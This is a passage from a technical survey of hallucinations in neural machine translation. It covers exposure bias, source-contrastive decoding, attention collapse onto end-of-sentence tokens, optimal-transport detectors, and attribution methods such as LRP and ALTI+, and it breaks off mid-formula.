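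Suppose the four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and losses of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The first is a hallucination. The risk is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.61. If training moves 0.2 of the probability from the hallucination to the second candidate, the risk falls to 0.49. This training therefore penalises the model for hallucinations that it would produce itself, which never appear in training with teacher forcing.

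Wang and Sennrich trained Transformers on German–English medical text and tested them on law, IT, the Koran and subtitles. They trained each model in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with minimum risk training. They did this with and without label smoothing, which gives a little of the target probability to every token in the vocabulary. Two native German speakers judged the output for fluency and adequacy. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partially fluent but its content was unrelated to the source, which is broader than full detachment. The table gives the share of hallucinations on the four unfamiliar domains at different beam sizes.

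| Training | Beam 1 | Beam 4 | Beam 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Ordinary, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| With label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| With label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Both reductions are statistically significant at a beam size of 4, with 500 translations per system. On medical text, the ordinary models hallucinated in only 1–2% of cases. Minimum risk training barely changed BLEU on medical text but raised it by 0.5 to 0.8 points on unfamiliar text. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that they fell consistently.

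In one of their examples, the model stops following the source partway through the sentence. The German *So höre nicht auf die Ableugner.* means "So do not listen to the deniers." The ordinary model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a standard warning from medicine leaflets. The "Do not" is right, but the rest is a very likely continuation in medical English that nothing in the German supports. After minimum risk training, the model produced "Do not apply to dleugner." This is a worse sentence, but the mangled last word shows that the model was still drawing on *Ableugner*.

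Wang and Sennrich also compared the average probability, at each position, of the token in the human translation with that of the token in a distractor, a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. On unfamiliar text, the ordinary model gave the human translation a higher probability only at the first few positions. After that, the two probabilities were similar. Minimum risk training widened the gap. This explains why larger beams produce more hallucinations. A wrong opening is more likely to stay in a larger beam through the first few steps, and after that the model hardly penalises it.

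This comparison is related to the log-ratio, but it changes the translation while keeping the source fixed, rather than the reverse. A human translation of a Koran verse might get a low probability because its English is unlike medical English, even if the model is using the German. So the similar probabilities suggest that the model uses the source only weakly, but they don't measure how much it does.

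Exposure bias is at most part of the explanation, since the better model still hallucinated in 26% of its translations of unfamiliar text after minimum risk training. The method also changes more than the prefixes. It optimises a score for the whole sentence instead of one token at a time, and that alone might improve adequacy. However, Voita and colleagues later found that minimum risk training raises source contribution, which gives some direct support for a link between exposure bias and use of the source.

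### Taking the source away

Ma and colleagues had tried a more direct test in 2018. Their system was a recurrent network with attention, in which a single context vector brings in the source at each step. Beside the normal decoder they ran an auxiliary one with the same weights and the same previous words as input, but with its context vector always set to zero. The auxiliary decoder needed its own internal state because the normal decoder's state already contains source information from earlier steps.

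The difference between the two decoders' predictions at each step measures dependence on the source. Ma and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two decoders' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the normal decoder. A value of zero means that removing the source does not change the predicted probabilities.

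Within a sentence, the scores vary as expected. In a translation beginning "after my study of electronics", the first half of "electronics" has a high score and the second half, "onics", a very low one, because hardly anything else could follow. Prepositions have lower scores than numbers. Results on unfamiliar text also give the hypothesis some support. Ma and colleagues trained five systems on the five domains from Koehn and Knowles's experiment, and each depended most on the source when translating text from its own domain. The medical system averaged 2.19 on medical text and between 1.38 and 1.69 on the other domains.

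The scores are hard to compare across systems, though. The IT system scored higher on legal text (3.60) than a system trained on all five domains (2.59), but in Koehn and Knowles's experiments a comparable IT system translated legal text far worse, with a BLEU score of 1.9 against 30.5 for the all-domain system. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better use of the source. Ma and colleagues sensibly compare each system only with itself. Even so, the IT system's score on legal text is only 17% below its score on its own domain, 4.31, while its translations of law are almost worthless. This suggests that a system can translate terribly while its predictions still change a great deal when the source is removed.

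They also measured the auxiliary decoder's perplexity to check whether it works as a language model. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Model | Law | Medical | Koran | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word only (2-gram) | 72.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 120.0 |
| Previous two words (3-gram) | 38.1 | 44.6 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
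| Recurrent language model | 19.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 30.9 |
| Decoder without source | 44.0 | 51.9 | 103.7 | 57.1 |

The decoder without a source did worse than a model that looks at only two previous words, and much worse than a neural language model. A decoder trained to translate evidently learns something about English, but does not contain a good language model to fall back on when it gets no useful information from the source. Fluent hallucinations are therefore more likely to be built from frequent phrases, which even a weak language model can complete, than from freely composed English. However, these were recurrent networks from 2018, and a Transformer decoder may contain a better language model.

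Voita and colleagues object to using the auxiliary decoder to measure source influence, because the normal decoder may be using the source even when the two make similar predictions. For example, the normal decoder might get "friendly" from the German *freundlich* while the auxiliary decoder predicts it from "The staff were very", and the divergence would still be small. Voita and colleagues also describe the auxiliary decoder as part of the training, which it was not, but their objection doesn't depend on that.

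The same limit applies to the log-ratio. Both measures show whether a prediction would change without the right source, which is all the formula for language-model mode requires. Neither shows how the decoder arrived at the prediction, so neither can confirm that it "ignores" the encoder. Large values are also ambiguous. The decoder never received a zero vector in training, so part of the change may come from disrupting the network rather than from removing information. A random source avoids this problem because it is an ordinary input.

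### Penalising words that need no source

If language-model mode causes hallucinations, making source-independent words less attractive during decoding should prevent some of them. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, designed a method that does this without retraining. Source-contrastive decoding runs the model on the true source $x$ and on a random segment $x'$ from the same test set. It then searches for the translation with the highest value of

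$$\sum_{t} \log\big(p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')\big)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.7. Subtracting the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by $1 - 0.7e^{-r_t}$, where $r_t$ is the log-ratio. With the earlier numbers, "friendly" falls from 0.62 to 0.21, while the properly translated word stays at almost exactly 0.40. The formula penalizes nearly every token of a hallucination as it does "friendly", so the hallucination should score lower than a translation whose words depend on the source.

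Sennrich and colleagues tested two multilingual Transformers, M2M-100 with 418 million parameters and the distilled SMaLL-100, on 57 language directions, most of them with little training data. They counted translations with a chrF2 score below 10 out of 100 as probable hallucinations. They say the cut-off of 1 that flagged only two of Guerreiro's 1.3 million translations came from a typing error in an earlier paper. Source-contrastive decoding alone reduced the share of probable hallucinations from 7.3% to 2.4% for M2M-100 and from 5.6% to 2.5% for SMaLL-100.

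The chrF2 count also includes translations into the wrong language, but these can't explain the reduction. Of M2M-100's 57,684 translations, the number below the cut-off fell from about 4,200 to about 1,400, while the number in English by mistake or in the source language rose from 315 to 422. The count also doesn't separate fully detached outputs from other very bad ones, and many of the outputs it includes were repetitive. The share of translations with oscillating text fell from 9.3% to 2.0%.

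The test provides little evidence about the rare German–English hallucinations in Guerreiro's dataset. Even without the method, both models had 0.0% of translations below the cut-off on the four directions with plentiful data, which include German–English. The method slightly lowered average quality on these directions, by 0.4 to 0.5 chrF2 points. Sennrich and colleagues also experimented with Llama 2, a large language model, but only to suppress output in the wrong language, so the experiment doesn't show whether a random source would expose hallucinations in such models.

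The result of this intervention favours the weak version of the hypothesis. For many of the failed sentences, the model produced a better translation once the formula lowered the scores of words that are likely regardless of the source. The strong version could not hold at every step of those translations. Where the true and the random source give the same probabilities, the formula multiplies every candidate token's score by 0.3 and leaves their order unchanged. The subtraction can therefore change which token ranks first only at a step where the source still makes a difference. In a translation that goes wrong early, that step may be one of the first few words.

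## Attention that collapses onto end-of-sentence and punctuation tokens

If a hallucinating decoder makes little use of the source, its cross-attention weights may show signs of this. Researchers usually inspect the weights in an attention map, a grid with a row for each output token and a column for each source token. For a good translation between languages with similar word order, the large weights lie roughly along the diagonal. In the maps that researchers came to associate with hallucinations, the same one or two columns hold most of the weight in every row, often those of the final full stop or the end-of-sentence (EOS) token.

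Guerreiro and colleagues trace this association back to Agarwal and colleagues, whose recurrent networks hallucinated after a small change to the source. A year later, Berard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019) applied the idea to Transformers in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*. They were building French–English and Japanese–English systems for a competition on noisy social media text, and they filtered their data by the proportion of source words that received less than 0.2 attention in total over the whole output.

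Raunak and colleagues found a milder form of the pattern in the 100 memorised training sentences. The model had hallucinated on many of these when they inserted a word. In the last decoder layer, the last source token received an average weight of 0.35 for the memorised sentences and 0.25 for the 100 random ones. The entropy of the attention, which is lower when the weight is concentrated on fewer tokens, was 1.85 for the memorised sentences and 2.70 for the random ones. This links concentrated attention to a risk of hallucination, but even in the random sentences, a quarter of the weight went to the last source token on average.

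### Why weight on EOS can mean skipping the source

Attention weights have to add up to 1 even when the next word is obvious from the prefix and the decoder needs nothing from the source. Weight placed on a token whose value vector is close to zero has little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models use attention to special tokens in this way, as a no-op.

In an example with invented numbers, the source has two words, a full stop and EOS, whose value vectors have lengths of 10, 10, 0.5 and 0.2. One output token gives them attention weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.85. The weighted vectors have lengths of 0.2, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.17, so EOS contributes a shorter vector than the second word, even though it gets 85% of the attention and the second word gets 3%. The cross-attention vector, which is the sum of all four, has a length of at most 0.72. If the residual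 connection carries a vector of length 10, adding the two gives a vector that is almost entirely residual.

With weights of 0.40, 0.05, 0 and 0.55, EOS still has more than half the total, but the first word now contributes a vector of length 4. EOS can therefore have most of the weight in two rows that differ by a factor of about six in how much they bring in from the source.

*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) provides evidence that real models have value vectors like these. According to a summary by Ferrando and colleagues, the value vectors of the final punctuation mark and EOS had almost no length. The weight on these tokens also tended to rise when the model was predicting something that depends heavily on the prefix, such as a particle, a postposition or the last piece of a split word.

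Ferrando and colleagues estimated how much of each cross-attention step's output in a German–English Transformer came from each source token and how much from the residual connection, based on how close each one's vector was to the output. EOS often had a large attention weight but contributed almost nothing to the output. Across 1,000 test sentences, the weight on EOS correlated strongly with the residual connection's share in almost every layer, and most strongly in the last few. The researchers conclude that the decoder uses the closing tokens to skip the source and let information from the target prefix through.

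This correlation is partly arithmetic. If EOS contributes almost nothing, moving weight to it takes weight away from tokens that do contribute, so the residual's share must grow. The result therefore confirms that skipping works as described and is a normal part of translation. It also concerns one layer at a time, and the residual may already carry source information from lower layers. A decoder that attends to the relevant source word in the fourth layer can put nearly all its weight on EOS in the sixth and still produce a word that depends on the source.

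Voita and colleagues measured a large influence of EOS, which is hard to reconcile with a value vector of almost no length. The models and methods both differ, and either could explain the discrepancy. But if EOS sometimes carries information about the whole sentence, attention weight on EOS doesn't always mean the model is ignoring the source.

### Correct translations with heavy weight on EOS

Guerreiro and colleagues included two scores based on this pattern among the ten methods that selected translations for their annotators. Both use the last decoder layer with its heads averaged. Write $\Omega$ for the attention map, with $m$ output tokens as rows and $n$ source tokens as columns, the last of them EOS. Attn-to-EOS is the average weight on EOS. Attn-ign-SRC, short for "ignored source", is the criterion of Berard and colleagues, the share of source tokens whose column adds up to less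 than 0.2:

$$\text{Attn-to-EOS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Omega_{i,n} \qquad \text{Attn-ign-SRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Omega_{i,j} < 0.2\right]$$

The table shows two invented attention maps, each with four output tokens, for a source of two words followed by a full stop and EOS. In the collapsed map, all four rows are identical.

| Row | Word 1 | Word 2 | Full stop | EOS |
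|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed map, each output token | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| **Collapsed map, column total** | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| Healthy map, output token 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Healthy map, output token 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Healthy map, output token 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Healthy map, output token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| **Healthy map, column total** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

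For the collapsed map, Attn-to-EOS is 3.40/4, or 0.85. Two of the four column totals are below 0.2, so Attn-ign-SRC is 0.5. For the healthy map, Attn-to-EOS is 2.30/4, or 0.575, which looks alarming by itself, but Attn-ign-SRC is 0 because every source token gets a fair amount of attention from at least one output token.

Translators judged almost all of the translations flagged by Attn-to-EOS to be correct, even though it flagged only those with the heaviest attention weight on EOS. The score uses only the last layer's attention, so the lower layers had probably already taken in the source information needed for the translation.

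Attn-ign-SRC, by contrast, was a good detector of hallucinations, second only to the model's log-probability among the heuristics. Guerreiro and colleagues call the difference surprising, since both scores were designed to find the same pattern. The attention maps that Attn-ign-SRC flagged were more varied than this pattern. Some concentrated attention on punctuation or other uninformative tokens. Others followed the diagonal, and these usually belonged to undergenerations. When an output stops partway through the source, the remaining source words get no attention, so they count as ignored.

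The score can also fall just because the output is longer, so a long hallucination can score low even when it is detached from the source. If the collapsed map had twelve identical rows instead of four, the two words would have totals of 0.24 and 0.36, both above the fixed cut-off of 0.2, and Attn-ign-SRC would fall from 0.5 to 0.

Nearly all the hallucinations that Attn-ign-SRC detected also had low log-probability, and Guerreiro and colleagues recommend using log-probability instead. That is sensible for detection, but the attention score provides evidence about whether the decoder uses the source that log-probability can't, because low confidence alone doesn't indicate where the problem lies.

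### How far attention is from normal

Both scores rest on a guess about what bad attention looks like. In their later paper on optimal transport, Guerreiro and colleagues measured how far a translation's attention is from a reference distribution. They first average the rows of the attention map, which gives one number per source token and a total of 1. The Wasserstein distance between two such distributions is the cheapest way of turning one into the other by moving mass between tokens:

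$$W(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{u,v}\gamma(u,v)\,c(u,v)$$

Here $\gamma(u,v)$ is the mass moved from token $u$ to token $v$, $c(u,v)$ is the cost per unit of mass, and the minimum is over all plans that turn $\mu$ into $\nu$.

Their first detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures the distance between the average row of the attention map and a uniform distribution over the source tokens. It treats any two different tokens as 1 apart, so the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The collapsed map has an average row of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.85. These values differ from the uniform 0.25 by 0.23, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.60, which gives a distance of 0.60. The healthy map has an average row of 0.125, 0.175, 0.125 and 0.575, which gives 0.325.

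Guerreiro and colleagues' second detector, Wass-to-Data, uses good translations as the reference. They took the 250,000 held-out translations that COMET rated highest and stored their average attention. For each new translation, the detector samples up to 1,000 stored ones of similar length and averages the four smallest distances to them. Here, moving attention adds more to the distance the further apart the two tokens are. Turning the healthy average into the collapsed one means moving 0.105 three places from the first word to EOS, 0.145 two places from the second word, and 0.025 one place from the full stop, so the distance is 0.315 + 0.29 + 0.025 = 0.63.

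A combined detector, Wass-Combo, uses the distance to uniform when that distance exceeds a level that only one in a thousand good translations reaches, and the distance to good translations otherwise. The table gives the AUROC of each detector on the annotated German–English data. AUROC is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination of the given type above a random other translation, so 50 is no better than guessing.

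| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-ign-SRC | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Log-probability | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Wass-to-Data | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Wass-Combo | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |

In nearly all fully detached hallucinations, attention is concentrated on a few source tokens. With thresholds set to catch 90% of these hallucinations, Wass-to-Unif also flags 3.3% of the other translations, compared with 4.6% for log-probability and 8.5% for Attn-ign-SRC. Wass-to-Unif still raises about one false alarm for every hallucination it catches in this dataset.

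Comparing an output's attention with that of good translations detects full detachment less well than comparing it with a uniform distribution, which no good translation follows. Perhaps some of the stored good translations place very heavy weight on EOS, so a collapsed map has close neighbours among them. That would not explain why such translations don't cause more false alarms for Wass-to-Unif, which should rate them as extreme too. Their weight may be less concentrated than that of a real hallucination, or the hallucinations may also collapse onto other tokens. The Wass-to-Unif score does not depend on which token receives the weight.

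The combined detector missed outputs that copied the German source, some of which the annotators had evidently labelled as fully detached. The attention maps of these copies are mostly diagonal, which is another reason to keep copies out of any test of language-model mode. The scores for strong detachment ranged from values typical of ordinary translations to values typical of full detachment.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested Romanian–English and Nepali–English, using a rougher standard. They had no labelled hallucinations for these pairs, so they counted a translation as one if at least two of three annotators had given it the lowest possible quality score. This produced 237 cases for Romanian, almost all fully detached, and 30 for Nepali, almost all oscillatory. Attn-ign-SRC reached an AUROC of 99.2 on the Romanian cases but only 28.7 on the Nepali ones, far worse than guessing. Wass-to-Unif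 reached 99.3 and 81.5. Concentrated attention therefore accompanies full detachment in more than one model but is a poor indicator of repetitive output.

### Attention layer by layer

All of these scores come from the last decoder layer. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (June 2026), Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk repeated the analysis for all six decoder layers, using the same model and annotated translations. They compared 324 hallucinations of all types with 2,882 translations that had no error label. For each output token, they measured the distance between its attention and the uniform distribution, then averaged over tokens and layers. They call this average the concentration. They also measured how far attention moved from one output token to the next.

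Hallucinations had more concentrated attention, with an average of 0.296 against 0.249 for correct translations. Their attention also moved less between tokens, 0.082 against 0.124, because it tends to stay on one part of the source instead of moving across it as the output grows. The paper's description of its method lists low concentration as the warning sign, but all of its results show the opposite, as do those of Guerreiro and colleagues.

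The best detector of full detachment was a simple measure of how little the attention moves across the source. For every output token, Onyshchuk and colleagues recorded which source position had the largest attention weight, then calculated how varied those positions were across the sentence. In fully detached hallucinations, the positions hardly varied in any layer, so nearly every output token had its largest weight on the same source token. The measure's AUROC for full detachment was 95.7, against 93.7 for the concentration measure. It was only 67.2 for strong detachment and 50.8, about chance, for repetitive output.

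How well attention concentration detects full detachment depends heavily on the layer. Its AUROC was 58.4 in the first layer, above 93 in the second through fifth, and 75.0 in the last. For strongly detached and repetitive outputs, concentration in the last layer did worse than chance.

The order of averaging probably explains much of the gap between that 75.0 and the 96.4 that Guerreiro and colleagues obtained from the same layer of the same model. In a perfect diagonal map with four source tokens, each of four output tokens puts all its weight on a different source token. If every move costs 1, each row is 0.75 from uniform, so the average over rows is 0.75. But the average row is exactly uniform, so its distance is 0. The collapsed map scores 0.60 either way. Averaging the rows first, as Guerreiro and colleagues did, therefore ranks the collapsed map as more suspicious, while measuring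 each row first, as Onyshchuk and colleagues did, ranks the diagonal as more suspicious. This difference matters most in the last layer, where attention is sharpest even for correct translations. The two papers also use different costs for moving mass.

In correct translations, attention was typically diffuse and moved quickly for about the first quarter of the output, then became more concentrated. In hallucinations, it was concentrated from the start. The medical system that produced "Do not drive or use machines" seemed to lose the source partway through, but the average hallucination in this dataset had unusual attention from the outset. These are averages over 324 outputs of several types, so some hallucinations may still lose the source later. The measures also don't show which token attention settled on, only that it was the same one.

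### Removing attention from the decoder

Correlations between attention and hallucination don't show which part of the network causes hallucinations. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, tried to find that part by removing parts of the network. They trained a standard Transformer on English–German news and tested it on 7,883 sentences from TED talks. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its adjusted BLEU score against the human translation was below 0.01, and found 652.

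They then fed the vectors from each decoder layer directly into the model's final output step to see how often the layer could already predict the next word correctly. They did this with the layer intact, with its self-attention removed, and with its cross-attention removed. They reasoned that removing a component involved in hallucination should narrow the gap in accuracy between the flagged sentences and the test set as a whole.

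| Layer and condition | All sentences | Flagged sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth layer, intact | 59.0% | 47.7% | 11.3 |
| Fifth layer, no self-attention | 35.8% | 24.2% | 11.6 |
| Fifth layer, no cross-attention | 23.3% | 21.5% | 1.8 |
| Sixth layer, intact | 68.0% | 55.3% | 12.7 |
| Sixth layer, no self-attention | 23.4% | 17.0% | 6.4 |
| Sixth layer, no cross-attention | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8 |

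Without cross-attention, the accuracy gap between the two groups almost disappears, and Yan and colleagues conclude that cross-attention is the component that hallucination affects most. The sixth layer is weak evidence for this, because both groups fall to about 5% accuracy, which leaves little room for a gap. The fifth layer is better evidence, because accuracy there stays above 20% and the gap still shrinks from 11.3 points to 1.8.

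Even so, a narrower gap doesn't show that the fault is in cross-attention. The two groups differ in their source sentences, and removing cross-attention cuts off that layer's access to the source. The gap would narrow in the same way if cross-attention worked perfectly but the encoder produced poor vectors for the flagged sentences. Yan and colleagues' encoder experiments point in this direction. Using only the source embeddings, before any encoder layer, they could predict 39.0% of the target words for the whole test set and 28.6% for the flagged sentences. After all six encoder layers, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%. Most of the difference was therefore already present in the embeddings, perhaps because the flagged sentences contain words the model had rarely seen. Yan and colleagues also found signs that cross-attention made up for some of the encoder's errors, although that comparison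 relies on two different scores.

The probe also didn't observe cross-attention during a real hallucination, because the decoder received the correct prefix from the human translation, as in teacher forcing. With this help, the model got 55.3% of the words right in sentences that it had translated very badly on its own. That suggests it could still use these sources when the prefix agreed with them, which fits the exposure-bias account. The rule also flagged one sentence in twelve without a human check, so some of the 652 may be free paraphrases or other bad translations.

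### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Every conclusion from an attention map assumes that the weights reflect what the model relies on, and many researchers dispute this. Guerreiro and colleagues call the assumption unreliable and cite several papers that question it, including *Attention is not Explanation*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà take a middle position, writing in their paper's title that attention weights in translation models fail to align words but "largely explain model predictions".

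That title distinguishes aligning words from explaining predictions. A word alignment records which source word an output word translates, and people can check it by hand. An explanation of a prediction should identify the inputs the model used, whether or not a translator would have chosen them. A large weight on EOS while the decoder is producing a particle is a bad alignment, since EOS has no meaning, but it may still correctly indicate that the decoder needed little from the source at that point. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that a faithful explanation need not resemble a human alignment.

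Raw attention weights match human word alignments poorly. Ferrando and colleagues compared the fifth decoder layer of their German–English model with human alignments for 508 sentence pairs. Raw weights had an alignment error rate of 47.7%. Multiplying each weight by its transformed value vector and using the length of the result lowered this to 41.4%. Their own measure, based on closeness to the layer's output, lowered it to 38.8%. Most of the improvement comes from accounting for the size of the vectors, which the weights leave out.

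Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, so they don't measure how much a prediction relies on the source. Averaging the heads can hide one head that follows the source closely when seven others put their weight on EOS.

A model can attend to the right words and still produce wrong output. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested their detector on summaries of news articles, where its balanced accuracy was 57.4%, with the threshold chosen on the same data. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained to check facts scored 72.1%. The researchers argue that a model may attend to exactly the right part of an article and still summarize it unfaithfully, in which case the error arises in how the decoder then uses the information.

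## How to measure what a prediction owes to the source

Attention weights can't show how much of a prediction comes from the source and how much from the target prefix, but two other methods estimate this. Voita and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to translation, and Ferrando and colleagues later introduced ALTI+, which extends Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, an earlier method for encoders. Both trace a prediction back through all the layers of the network and give each source and prefix token a share of it. The shares add up to 1, and the source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' shares. A source contribution of 0.8 means that the method attributes 80% of the prediction to the source and 20% to the prefix.

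LRP divides the score of one predicted token, which is a single number, while ALTI+ divides the output vector of the last decoder layer. They also follow different rules, so the same prediction can have a source contribution of 0.8 under one method and a quite different value under the other.

### Relevance with a fixed total

LRP dates from 2015 and originally explained the decisions of image classifiers. In translation, it starts from the logit of the most probable next token, which is the token's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. LRP passes this number down through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron receives an amount of relevance from the layer above and divides it among the neurons that fed into it. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and $f$ is the prediction, the total has to stay the same in every layer:

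$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f \qquad \text{for every layer } l$$

Voita and colleagues chose LRP because of this conservation principle. Since the total is constant, they can set it to 1 and read each input's relevance as a proportion. Other measures of influence have no fixed total, so Ma and colleagues' score of 2.19 for a medical system on medical text, for example, can't be read as a proportion.

### How one neuron divides its relevance

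Conservation fixes the total but not how a neuron divides it, and Voita and colleagues use the αβ-rule for that. An input neuron with value $x_i$ and connection weight $w_{ij}$ sends the amount $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$. The rule treats positive and negative amounts separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

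Here $z_{ij}^{+}$ is the amount if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $z_j^{+}$ is the sum of the positive amounts that reach the neuron. The terms with a minus sign are defined the same way for negative amounts. Voita's team set α to 1 and β to 0, so only positive amounts count.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives 3 from a source token and 1 from a prefix token. The positive amounts add up to 4, so the source gets 3/4, or 0.75, and the prefix gets 0.25. If a second source token now sends −2, the neuron's total drops from 4 to 2, but the shares stay the same because the rule ignores the −2. Other rules give different answers for this neuron:

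| Rule | Source | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| αβ-rule with α = β = ½ | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| z-rule (each amount divided by the total of 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The z-rule counts the −2 against the source, which may seem more natural, but its results aren't always shares between 0 and 1. If the source contributes 3 and the prefix contributes −2.9, the total is 0.1, and the rule assigns 30 to the source and −29 to the prefix. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes this instability when the total is near zero and describes the usual fix, the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator.

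Earlier LRP work on translation used the ε-rule. Voita and colleagues preferred the αβ-rule because it keeps all relevance positive, and they rejected α = β = ½ because the patterns in its heatmaps looked unreasonable to them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the ε-rule has worked well on language, while αβ-type rules have suited image networks better. The choice of rule is therefore debatable, and a different rule could change every source contribution.

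*Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that conservation is also only approximate in practice, because biases absorb some of the relevance. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds whatever its input. If the neuron above has a bias of 1, the positive amounts add up to 5, so the source gets 0.6, the prefix gets 0.2 and the remaining 0.2 belongs to no token. Rescaling the two shares restores 0.75 and 0.25 for this neuron, but across a whole network, neurons with large biases pass on less relevance than the others.

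A more serious objection comes from *When Explanations Lie* (2019), which found that when α is 1 and β is 0, the combined effect of many layers converges to a rank-1 matrix. The relative pattern of relevance over the inputs is then the same whichever output LRP starts from. For example, suppose neuron A passes 0.75 of its relevance to one neuron in the layer below and 0.25 to another, while neuron B passes them 0.40 and 0.60. After one layer, the first receiving neuron's share differs by 0.35 depending on whether the relevance came from A or B. If each further layer divides relevance in the same way, that difference shrinks to 0.12 after two layers and 0.002 after six.

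The experiments in that paper used image classifiers. In a translation decoder, some relevance goes to the encoder at every layer instead of travelling all the way down. The pattern can also vary from sentence to sentence, since the way relevance is divided depends on the neurons' values. Still, the objection makes it doubtful that LRP can finely distinguish between two candidate words for the same position.

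### From the decoder to the encoder

The αβ-rule applies directly to layers that add up weighted inputs, but not to the softmax, layer normalisation or residual connections. For these, Voita and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus a term for each input. With a reference point of zero and $n$ inputs, the amount that input $i$ sends to output $j$ is

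$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)\, x_i$$

The first term divides the function's value at zero equally among the inputs. The second term is the input multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that input. The αβ-rule then turns these amounts into shares.

A softmax over attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For the first weight, $f_j(0)$ is 1/3, which is split equally among the scores, so each starts with 1/9, or 0.11. Adding the gradient terms of 0.45, −0.16 and 0 gives 0.56, −0.05 and 0.11. Setting the negative amount to zero and normalizing gives relevance shares of 0.83, 0 and 0.17. The third score gets 17% only because of the equal split. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, LRP can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, depending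 on the rule.

Residual connections are simpler, because adding two vectors gives each input a gradient of 1 and the sum is zero at the reference point. If a coordinate receives 2 from cross-attention and 6 from the residual connection, cross-attention gets 0.25 of that coordinate's relevance and the residual connection gets 0.75.

At each of the six decoder layers, some relevance "leaks" to the encoder through cross-attention and the rest goes down to the layer below. Source information that an upper layer received through its residual connection is therefore credited further down, at the layer where it entered the decoder. The relevance that remains at the bottom is assigned to the prefix tokens, and the source contribution is the sum of the six leaks. In a second stage, LRP passes the leaked relevance through the encoder to the source tokens. The encoder conserves relevance too, so this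 stage affects only how the total is divided among the source tokens.

A token's relevance is the sum over all the numbers in its vector. Write $R_t(x_i)$ for the relevance of source token $x_i$ at step $t$ and $R_t(y_j)$ for that of prefix token $y_j$. Then

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{target}) = \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} R_t(y_j), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

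At the first step, $R_1(\text{source})$ is 1 by definition. LRP always explains the token that the model ranks first, which may differ from the next word of the human translation when researchers use that translation as the prefix.

### ALTI+ and the output of one block

ALTI+ starts from the fact that each attention block adds up vectors. The output of cross-attention is the sum of one vector for every source token, the vector from the residual connection and a bias, followed by layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Once the standard deviation is fixed at the value it had for this input, the rest of the operation can be applied to each vector separately. Ferrando and colleagues can therefore write the output as a sum of transformed vectors:

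$$\tilde{y}_t = \sum_j T(e_j) + T(\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t) + \epsilon$$

Here $T(e_j)$ is the transformed vector for source position $j$, $T(\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t)$ is the transformed residual, and $\epsilon$ collects the biases. A source token has a large influence if its transformed vector is close to the output. ALTI+ measures closeness with the Manhattan distance $d_j$, which adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates. If $\|\tilde{y}_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the output's coordinates, the share of vector $j$ is

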